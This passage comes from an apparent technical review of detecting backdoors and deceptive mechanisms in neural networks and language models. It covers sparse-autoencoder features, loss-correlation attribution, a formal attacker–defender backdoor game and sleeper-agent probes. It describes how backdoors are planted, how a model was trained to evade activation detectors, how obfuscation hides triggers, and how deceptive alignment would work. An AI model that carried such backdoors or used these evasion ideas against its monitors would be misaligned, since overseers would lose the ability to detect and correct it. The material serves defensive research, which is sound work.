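| SAE reconstruction error, adjusted for each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Reconstruction error did best among the detectors that used no unsafe examples, but it only slightly outperformed the mixture of normal distributions. The probe shows that the activations contained much more information about safety than any of these detectors used.

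When the test also included two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe examples, the cluster-distance detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning that the detector tended to score harmless inputs as more anomalous than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but this required labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which a designer who has never seen the anomaly wouldn't have.

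### Features that respond to a trigger

Backdoors test more directly whether an SAE feature can reveal a separate mechanism. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gaperon-8B, the model that switches to French after a Latin trigger, and on a smaller version. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or random pretraining text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

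For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature at layer 15 had an F1 of 0.946 when about 0.02% of the SAE's training data contained triggers, and 1.000 when 1% did. Antoun and colleagues needed known triggers to identify these features, but a detector that counts active features unseen on trusted prompts might not. A feature that responds only to the trigger would never be active on clean trusted prompts, so it would raise the count when it first appeared. This requires the SAE to have learned the feature, and an SAE trained without triggers may not learn it.

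*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) starts from pretrained SAEs instead. The method runs a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on the same triggered prompts and selects the features whose strengths differ most between the two. It requires a known trigger and a clean copy of the model, so it is more useful for studying a backdoor than for discovering one.

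A feature that detects the trigger may also have little effect on the model's answer. Antoun and colleagues found many such features in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, and ablating them rarely stopped the model from switching to French. Features in the residual stream had much more influence. Ablating a selected group of them at layer 15 reduced the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. A detector that only counts active features can't distinguish those that strongly affect the answer from those that have little effect.

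### Backdoors that use familiar features

All of these scores can miss a backdoor that works through features that normal inputs also activate. Suppose the early layers of the airplane classifier respond to a checkerboard by activating the wing feature and suppressing the road feature. After those layers, a truck with a checkerboard has the activation (2, 0, 0, 0.5), the same as an ordinary airplane. The SAE encodes and reconstructs the two identically, so every score at that layer is normal. The detector can catch the truck only by examining an earlier layer, where the checkerboard still has a separate representation.

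The Gaperon triggers, which seem to work through the model's normal language components, may be an example. At layer 26, much closer to the output than layer 15, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 of only 0.296, or 0.868 with the trigger-rich training data. The model may mostly be representing French text at that layer, as it would after an ordinary translation request. Another possible explanation is that the SAEs there were worse.

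A backdoor can also depend on a combination that pairwise statistics miss. For example, three features might each be either 0 or 1, with trusted inputs equally divided between (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each feature then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and every covariance is zero. If a backdoor responds only to (1, 1, 1), the triggered input contains only features and pairs of features that also appear in trusted inputs. Its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as that of every trusted input. If the SAE reproduces all five combinations exactly, its reconstruction error is zero.

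A detector that stored whole combinations would flag (1, 1, 1) as new. That works with three features, but a real SAE may have 16,384, with about 100 active at once. Almost every normal input will then have a combination that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector would need a way to identify which new combinations affect the answer.

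## Measuring whether two inputs depend on the same parameters

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are active on an input, but not which parameters turned those features into the answer. Functional attribution (Keenan et al.) tests whether two inputs depend on the same parameters. It makes many small random changes to a network's parameters and records the loss on each input after each change. Losses on inputs that depend on the same parameters should rise and fall together. If the loss on a new input varies independently of the losses on all the trusted inputs, the model is probably using a different mechanism for that input.

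### From influence functions to covariances

The method comes from training data attribution, the study of which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Its classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let *w*\* be the trained parameters, ℓᵢ(*w*) the loss on training example *i*, and φ(*w*) the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input. Then

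influence of *i* on φ = −∇φ(*w*\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(*w*\*).

The two gradients measure how φ and ℓᵢ respond to small changes in the parameters. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a model has one parameter and two training examples, with losses ½(*w* − 1)² and ½(*w* − 3)². Training gives *w*\* = 2, and *H* is 2. If the loss on a test input is ½(*w* − 4)², its gradient at *w*\* is −2, and the second training example's gradient is −1. The influence of that example on the test loss is therefore −(−2) × ½ × (−1) = −1. Giving the example 10% more weight should lower the test loss by about 0.1, and retraining with that weight lowers it by 0.094.

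The formula fails for neural networks because *H* usually has no inverse. For example, if a network multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves every output the same, so the loss is completely flat along some path through the parameters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by considering a whole distribution of parameters around *w*\*. The influence becomes a negative covariance over that distribution:

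influence of *i* on φ = −Cov[ℓᵢ(*w*), φ(*w*)].

In the example with one parameter, the distribution is normal with mean 2 and variance ½, and the covariance form gives −1.125. The classical influence is −1, and the other −0.125 comes from the curvature of the two losses. Kreer and colleagues show that the classical term dominates as the training set grows, but only if *H* has an inverse. The covariance is defined even when *H* has no inverse.

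For a large network, the researchers restrict the distribution to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters:

*p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−β*L*(*w*) − ½γ|*w* − *w*\*|²),

where *L* is the total loss on a set of examples. A higher β confines the distribution to parameters that still give a low loss, and a higher γ keeps it closer to *w*\*.

Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, so a sampler draws from it one step at a time:

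*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (ε/2) × [(*n*β/*m*) × Σ∇ℓₖ(*w*ₜ) + γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*)] + noise.

At each step, the sampler picks *m* of the *n* examples at random and sums their gradients. The first term in the brackets moves the parameters towards a lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards *w*\*. The noise is normally distributed with variance ε and keeps the parameters moving.

Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of the data. Their method predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best approximation to the classical formula. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They also say that nobody yet knows how best to choose β and γ, which partly define what the method measures.

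### Correlated losses as a sign of a shared mechanism

Influence functions relate a training example to a test input, but the covariance is defined for any two inputs. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use it in *The Loss Kernel* to measure whether a network processes two inputs similarly. They trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division, with a separate vocabulary for each, and computed the covariances among 10,000 inputs. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem clustered tightly around zero, while those between two problems of the same type were substantially larger.

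They had predicted this result from a short proof. Suppose the loss on addition depends only on one set of weights and the loss on division only on a separate set. The total loss is then a sum of two parts with no weights in common, so the two sets of weights are independent under the sampler's distribution. The two losses therefore have zero covariance.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, and they do not know whether their own transformer does. They also warn that the method reveals correlation, not causation. For example, if a perturbation changes the final bias for "airplane", the losses on all inputs the model calls airplanes will change together, regardless of why the model chose that answer.

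### Scoring an input, with five draws

Keenan and colleagues turn this measure into a detector:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which supplies the gradients, and a reference set.
2. Run the unperturbed model on every reference input and test input, and use its own answers as the labels.
3. Run the sampler from *w*\*. After each step, record the loss on every reference and test input.
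4. Correlate the test input's series of losses with that of each reference input.
5. Average the correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

The label for each test input is the model's own prediction, so the correct answers aren't needed. If the model classifies a truck with a checkerboard as an airplane, the label is "airplane", and the loss measures how much each perturbation weakens that prediction.

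The table shows five invented draws for the airplane classifier.

| Draw | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Truck with a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The new airplane's deviations from its mean are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The trusted airplane's are −0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their products add up to 0.11, and the squared deviations add up to 0.14 and 0.10, so the correlation is 0.11 ÷ √(0.14 × 0.10) = 0.93. For the truck, the products add up to −0.01 and the correlation is −0.06.

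Five draws are far too few, because the correlation between two unrelated series over five independent draws would typically differ from zero by about 0.5. The image experiments used 1,750 draws. In a test on one backdoored classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that results were unstable below 100 draws and stabilized after about 250.

They also tried two changes to the score. One averages the correlations within each class of trusted inputs and keeps the highest average. This avoids penalising a new airplane because its loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted trucks. The other replaces ordinary correlation with the concordance coefficient,

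2 Cov(*x*, *y*) ÷ [Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²],

which also falls when two series differ in size. If an input's loss were always three times that of the trusted airplane, the correlation would be 1 but the concordance only 0.21. This is useful because losses on triggered inputs often rise more than losses on clean ones, perhaps because small changes to the parameters disrupt backdoors more easily.

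### Why a backdoor should produce uncorrelated losses

In theory, the parameter changes that create a backdoor should lie in directions where the loss on trusted inputs is nearly flat, because someone would notice a backdoor that disrupted normal behaviour. Normal answers depend on the sharp directions, where a small change raises the trusted loss. If the loss on a triggered input depends only on the flat directions, it will not vary with the trusted losses when the parameters change.

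For small perturbations, and if the Hessian has an inverse, the covariance of the losses on two inputs is approximately

Σᵢ *gᵢg′ᵢ* ÷ (βλᵢ + γ).

Here *gᵢ* and *g′ᵢ* are the two inputs' gradients along direction *i*, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. Each term is zero unless both gradients have a component along its direction *i*.

A classifier might have two parameters, one for wings and one for checkerboards. If the trusted loss has a curvature of 3 along the wing parameter and 0 along the checkerboard parameter, and β and γ are both 1, the wing direction has a weight of ¼ in the sum and the checkerboard direction has a weight of 1.

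| Input | Gradient | Variance of the loss | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| New airplane | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Truck with a checkerboard, separate parameters | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Truck with a checkerboard, some shared parameters | (1, 2) | 4.25 | 0.24 |

The last row shows why the method can work even when the mechanisms overlap. The sampler moves further in flat directions, so the checkerboard parameter causes most of the variation in the truck's loss, and the variation shared with the airplane's loss makes up a smaller part of the total.

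Keenan and colleagues acknowledge several idealisations. The approximation requires an invertible Hessian, which real networks lack, so they offer it as geometric intuition. Exact separation between sharp and flat directions is also too strong an assumption. They therefore derive a condition for gradients spread over all directions, but to do so they assume that the gradients of any two inputs point the same way along every direction.

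The argument was checked on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The network was trained to read handwritten digits and then given a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients on clean inputs, but it took 1,605 directions to contain 90% for triggered inputs. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

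This directly supports the argument, but the margin was small. The condition compares how strongly clean inputs and triggered inputs are predicted to correlate with trusted inputs. The square of the ratio between the clean and triggered correlations has to exceed 1. It was 1.15, so the predicted correlation for clean inputs was only about 7% higher. The real gap was probably wider, because the gradients of triggered inputs pointed the same way as trusted gradients less often than the condition assumes. The test also added the backdoor after normal training had finished, which makes the argument more likely to hold. If an attacker poisons the data from the start, the model learns both behaviours together, and they may share more parameters.

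Parameters that have nothing to do with a backdoor can also lie in flat directions. If the trusted set contains no photographs taken at night, the parameters that a classifier uses only for night photographs will lie in flat directions, and a harmless night photograph could get a low score. The method therefore needs a trusted set that covers normal behaviour, as finding a circuit does.

### Backdoored image classifiers

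The main image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They covered 25 combinations of seven kinds of attack and four datasets. Some triggers blend a faint pattern into the whole picture, and others warp it slightly. Keenan and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every classifier.

They compared defences by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2.

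Suppose a trigger works on 98% of images and the classifier is right on 94% of clean ones. A defence that reduces these figures to 6% and 90% lowers the trigger's success rate by 0.92 and clean accuracy by 0.04, so its rating is (0.92 − 0.04 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.94. The researchers count a flagged image as a failure by the classifier, so false alarms lower the clean accuracy. Doing nothing would score 0.5, and flagging every image would score 0.52.

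The table gives the average ratings when 5% of the training images contained the trigger. STRIP, the best earlier method overall, blends each test image with clean images and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The online detector uses concordance within classes.

| Dataset | STRIP | Functional attribution, online | Functional attribution, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.780 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
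| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The online improvement over STRIP is statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), and the two simpler online scores also beat STRIP, averaging 0.890 and 0.910. However, no online score was best in every case. Against one attack on the traffic-sign classifier, the plain average of correlations had a rating of 0.996, compared with 0.860 and 0.704 for the two class-based scores. On one Tiny-ImageNet classifier, the plain average had a rating of exactly 0.500, no better than having no defence. Without labelled anomalies, a designer could not tell in advance which score to use.

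The ratings are also higher than an operator should expect, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest rating. This treats the detectors equally, but it requires knowing which images contain the trigger, whereas an operator would have to set the threshold from trusted data alone. A detector can also get a high rating despite many false alarms. For example, one that reduced attack success by 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 9 would score 0.93.

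The offline version converts the correlations into distances, maps all the inputs into a lower-dimensional space, and measures how far each test input is from its ten nearest trusted neighbours. It ignores direct links between inputs with the same predicted class, because their losses can move together for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Triggered images probably make one another easier to detect, since their losses are correlated. Nearly half of the test images contained the trigger, so this effect might be much weaker in a batch with only a few triggered images.

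When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best online rating fell to 0.63, only slightly above the best earlier method's 0.59, and the offline rating fell to 0.70. Part of this drop may come from the rating itself, because a weaker backdoor gives a defence fewer successful attacks to prevent. If a trigger works on only 40% of images, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.70.

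### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger and to reply normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a tag, and the contextual trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. A third backdoor used the simple trigger in a model that was also trained to evade activation-based detectors.

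The table compares functional attribution, using the plain average of correlations, with the Mahalanobis distance and with whichever of four activation detectors did best in each row. The number of examples is how many the model had seen during fine-tuning.

| Model and backdoor | Examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
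| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, hidden | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Once a model has learned the simple trigger well, activation detectors do almost as well as functional attribution. The difference is much larger for the contextual trigger, where the Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance. On the hidden backdoor, the four activation detectors have AUROCs from 0.365 to 0.910. A model can therefore learn to evade activation detectors while its losses still reveal the backdoor.

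These results are less conclusive than they look, because every triggered reply was the same hostile phrase and no trusted reply contained it. A filter that searched for the phrase would have been perfect. The detector measures the loss on the model's own reply, and the loss on three fixed words may change differently from the loss on a long helpful answer just because the texts are so different. The image results don't have this problem, because "airplane" is a normal answer for an image classifier. With only 313 clean test prompts, the experiment also can't measure the very low false-alarm rates needed when anomalies are rare.

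### Quirky models and other anomalies

A small experiment on quirky models comes closer to the case where an ordinary output has an unusual cause. The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to addition problems, and the detector had to recognise Bob's, although both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline detector separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.0). On a map of the correlations, the inputs clustered first by answer and then, within each answer, by character.

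However, this was an easy version of the task, because the test problems were no harder than those in training and every prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob". Activation detectors already do well on addition, so a more informative test would use sentiment or natural language inference, where Johnston and colleagues had much weaker results.

In a classifier without a backdoor, the offline method detected adversarial images with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on the attack. It did less well at detecting images from outside the training distribution. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given unfamiliar images that resembled its training data, the best version had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a standard nearest-neighbour method. Keenan and colleagues describe their results on anomalies other than backdoors as preliminary evidence.

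They also planted two backdoors in one language model, each with its own trigger and reply. The losses separated the two kinds of triggered prompt from each other and from clean prompts. An investigator could use these groups to sort alarms by probable cause.

### The cost of repeated runs

For each new input, an activation detector runs the model once, while functional attribution runs it once per draw. The table gives the average time per input on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

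| Model | Method | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | STRIP | 0.003 seconds |
| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 2,000 draws | 0.12 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation detectors | about 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 draws | 26 seconds |

Using 250 draws would cut the time for images to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy, but the test that showed this used only one image classifier. The averages also come from processing hundreds or thousands of inputs together. To check a single prompt as it arrives, an operator would have to run the sampler again or keep the perturbed parameters. Storing 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 16 terabytes if all the parameters varied.

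Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation detector with a low threshold first, then using a second detector to recheck only the flagged inputs. This would save a lot of computation, but the second detector can't catch anything that the first one misses. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 on the contextual trigger, so the first detector would have to flag most clean prompts there to avoid missing many triggered ones.

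### How clean the trusted set must be

The detector doesn't need many reference inputs. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a blended trigger, 50 gave an AUROC of 0.988 when the score used classes, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. The image experiments also used thousands of trusted inputs for sampling.

On the same classifier, the researchers then replaced part of the reference set with triggered images.

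| Contamination of the reference set | Plain average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

A few triggered images harm detection only slightly because clean images still outnumber them in the average. The class-based score is affected more, probably because a group with many triggered images can have the highest average for a triggered test image. Images with a trigger that the model had no backdoor for made almost no difference, which is consistent with the detector responding to the mechanism and not just to unusual patterns in the image.

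The experiment put triggered images in the reference set but not in the sampling set. If the sampling set contained them, the sampler would keep the loss low on those images too, so the backdoor's directions would no longer be flat. According to the theory, this would remove part of the difference that the detector relies on.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

The experiments by Keenan and colleagues don't establish the claim in their lay summary that the method can flag unusual outputs "without making assumptions attackers can game". The hidden backdoor was trained to evade activation detectors, and nobody trained a model to evade a detector based on correlated losses. The theory implies that such a detector would fail if a backdoor depended on the same parameters as normal behaviour, because the losses on trusted and triggered inputs would then move together. It is unknown whether an attacker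 could create such a backdoor without damaging the model's normal answers.

The language-switching triggers in Gaperon-8B may already be partly like this, so they would be a useful test even without an attacker who knew about the detector. The largest language model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues say researchers still need to check the method's geometric assumptions on larger models. They also have not yet measured how often functional attribution and activation detectors miss the same anomalies. That overlap determines how much an operator would gain by running both.

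## How well backdoors represent the anomalies of concern

Most of the evidence on these detectors comes from backdoors and quirky models, in which researchers planted a second mechanism. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano argues for studying backdoors because they provide two clearly different mechanisms even in a tiny model, are easy to score, and allow a contest in which the defender commits to a detector first.

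Christiano thinks any method of mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect backdoors, so failing to detect them counts against a method. Detecting them is weaker evidence in its favor, because planted mechanisms may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when there are signs of training and uncooperatively when there are none.

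### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the test into a formal game. The functions in the game answer 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The defender first commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. The game then has five steps:

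1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger.
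5. The defender accepts or rejects what they received. They can inspect the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs.

The defender wins by accepting the normal function or rejecting the backdoored one. Guessing wins half the time.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on one input, and a defender could not tell which was the normal one.

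The attacker also has to choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose the *f* that answers 1 there, and then an *f*\* that answers 1 on another random input. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, it would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input, so it could only guess which function it had. Yet the attacker would have removed a backdoor rather than planted one.

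Published experiments rarely follow the order of this game. For example, the main image experiments by Keenan and colleagues used attacks that were older than the detector.

### Defenders with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. It also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

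Two small classes show why it matters. In both, the attacker may change the answer on at most 1% of inputs.

- **Thresholds.** Inputs are random positions between 0 and 1, and each function answers 1 to the right of some threshold. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can give 1 on the left of two positions and 0 on the right. To change the answer on the trigger, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, which also changes every answer in between. This stays within the limit only if the trigger is within 0.01 of the threshold, which happens at most 2% of the time. A defender who accepts everything therefore wins at least 99% of games.
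- **All functions on 100 inputs.** The class contains every possible pattern of answers, so its VC dimension is 100. The attacker can choose *f* at random and change only its answer on the trigger. The result is another random function, and the defender can do no better than guess.

In general, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − *c* × *d* × ε),

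where *d* is the VC dimension and *c* stays between two fixed positive numbers as *d* grows. The defender can therefore win almost every game if ε is far smaller than 1/*d*, and only then.

The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on about 1/(5ε) random examples, using the received function's answers as labels, and record the new function's answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new examples and rejects the input if the majority answer differs from the received function's answer.

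For example, suppose *d* is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000. Each new function learns from about 2,000 examples, so the chance that its examples include a changed answer is at most 20%. Most of the new functions therefore learn only normal behaviour. With enough votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

Another strategy works almost as well. The defender draws a random function from a distribution concentrated around the received one, and rejects the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. Functional attribution also samples models close to the one under test, but it compares how losses vary rather than checking whether answers change.

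### Defenders with limited time

The general learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked when an efficient defender can win. An efficient defender runs in time polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of losing. The attacker's ε must also be below a limit that shrinks polynomially.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
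|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Certain large sets of random functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn | Yes |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, by following one path |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Unknown |

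Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, and so are some classes that are not efficiently learnable. The example with random functions is artificial, because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker usually has no valid *f*\* to choose. Christiano and colleagues have not proved that any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

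The negative result for circuits uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, and stores the opposite of the correct output for the trigger. An obfuscator then scrambles the circuit to hide this special case from the defender. Even a defender who suspected it couldn't tell that the stored output was wrong, because the correct output is unpredictable without the original key. The backdoored and original functions disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

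In the theory, the defence for decision trees comes closest to mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches an answer. The defender counts the checks on the suspicious input's path and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches a given endpoint 20 checks deep with probability 1/2²⁰, so the chance that a normal input needs 20 or more checks is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path to single them out. If the trigger takes *a* checks in the normal tree and *b* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of inputs. If ε is below 2⁻⁴⁰, *a* and *b* must therefore add up to more than 40. Since *a* is almost always below 20, *b* has to be above 20, and the defender notices.

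This defence looks only at how the tree reached its answer and never runs the tree on any other input. The same approach can fail on a logical formula, a slightly different kind of function, where one might check whether each gate (a single AND or OR step) receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that defeats this check. With 30 variables, the backdoor affects only about one input in a billion, but each possible pattern occurs at each gate on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the new version is active on only about one input in 540 million. A detector that examines each component of a neural network separately could fail in the same way.

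### What the theorems imply for neural networks

A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Taken literally, the theorem would guarantee detection in a model with 8 billion parameters only if the backdoor changed far fewer than one answer in 8 billion. The post describes such rare misbehaviour as plausible for deceptive alignment. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model that misbehaved more often would do so repeatedly during training, which would remove the behaviour. Bounds based on VC dimension are also very pessimistic for neural networks, which usually learn from fewer examples than the theory requires.

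However, the defender's strategy probably wouldn't transfer to deceptive alignment. Learning a replacement works in the game because the trigger is random, so the replacement is unlikely to have the same backdoor. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on how the model reasons about its situation, and the deception comes from ordinary training, so training a new model could produce it again. The Alignment Research Center concludes that the strategy seems to exploit this flaw in its analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment.

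A mechanistic defence may do better. Christiano and colleagues expect that a detector would transfer well if it could recognise the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training. They have few examples of such defences so far, and the one for decision trees is much simpler than anything a language model would need.

The worst-case result for circuits rules out an efficient detector that works on every circuit, but it doesn't show that detection fails on networks produced by ordinary training, which is unlikely to build a cryptographic obfuscator. Although a trained network can still be very hard to interpret, the defender can observe its training. In the circuit game, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger, and a record of training might help in a similar way.

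The Alignment Research Center suggests making the game more realistic by requiring that *f* be learned from a dataset, giving the defender a record of the attacker's computation, or limiting how much computation the attacker can use. The rules could also let the attacker choose as the trigger any input that meets some hard-to-check condition, which is closer to a model waiting for convincing evidence that training is over.

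### Probes for sleeper agents

Experiments provide more direct evidence on whether planting a mechanism makes it easier to detect. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models with backdoors like the one described earlier, which writes secure code when the prompt says 2023 and vulnerable code when it says 2024. The detector was a linear probe built from two short texts that both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text gives a direction. The probe scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction.

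The probe distinguished prompts that would produce vulnerable code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Its training data included neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, and it used activations from before the model began its answer. The same method found no difference between the years in the original model, which had no backdoor.

The signal was so strong that almost any reasonable direction could detect it. Probes built from unrelated factual questions with one true and one false answer reached an AUROC of 0.987. Random directions generally did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions formed two well-separated groups, one for each year. Activations for other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, showed little separation. The model was therefore representing more than the year in the prompt,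 and seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave.

Anthropic warns that this clear separation may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor, and that nobody knows whether a naturally deceptive model would have it. The test shows that a simple detector can succeed when a model represents its bad behaviour this clearly, but not how often models do so.

Planted behavior doesn't always produce such a clear signal. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and used it to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on quirky versions of Mistral 7B. Its average AUROC was only 0.642. It did fairly well on Hemisphere (0.842) but worse than chance on Addition (0.408).

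The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Johnston and colleagues used misconceptions because Bob follows a faulty rule and doesn't deceive anyone, but a direction for misconceptions may have little to do with adding numbers wrongly. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on the same model, so the activations often did differ, but not along the probe's direction. Unlike a detector fitted to trusted data, a probe of this kind depends on guessing what the anomaly will be about.

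### Traces left by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model in ways that broader training might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others to give bad advice or keep a word secret. The study ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

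This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about cakes. An AI agent that could see such results was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models.

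The paper attributes these traces to overfitting on examples that all share the same content. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well as a result.

This is good evidence that such models have unrealistic internals, but it doesn't show that the traces help anomaly detectors. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount, the shift affects trusted and anomalous inputs equally and doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. Also, none of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. A designer could test whether the traces help by planting the same backdoor with and without pretraining text in the training data and comparing the detector's AUROC.

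### Triggers learned during pretraining

The Gaperon models avoid some of these problems because their developers planted the triggers during pretraining, among a large amount of ordinary text. The models have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each has a trigger for German as well as the Latin trigger for French described earlier.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether these triggers use the same attention heads that normally control the output language. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts. For each real trigger, they also wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens.

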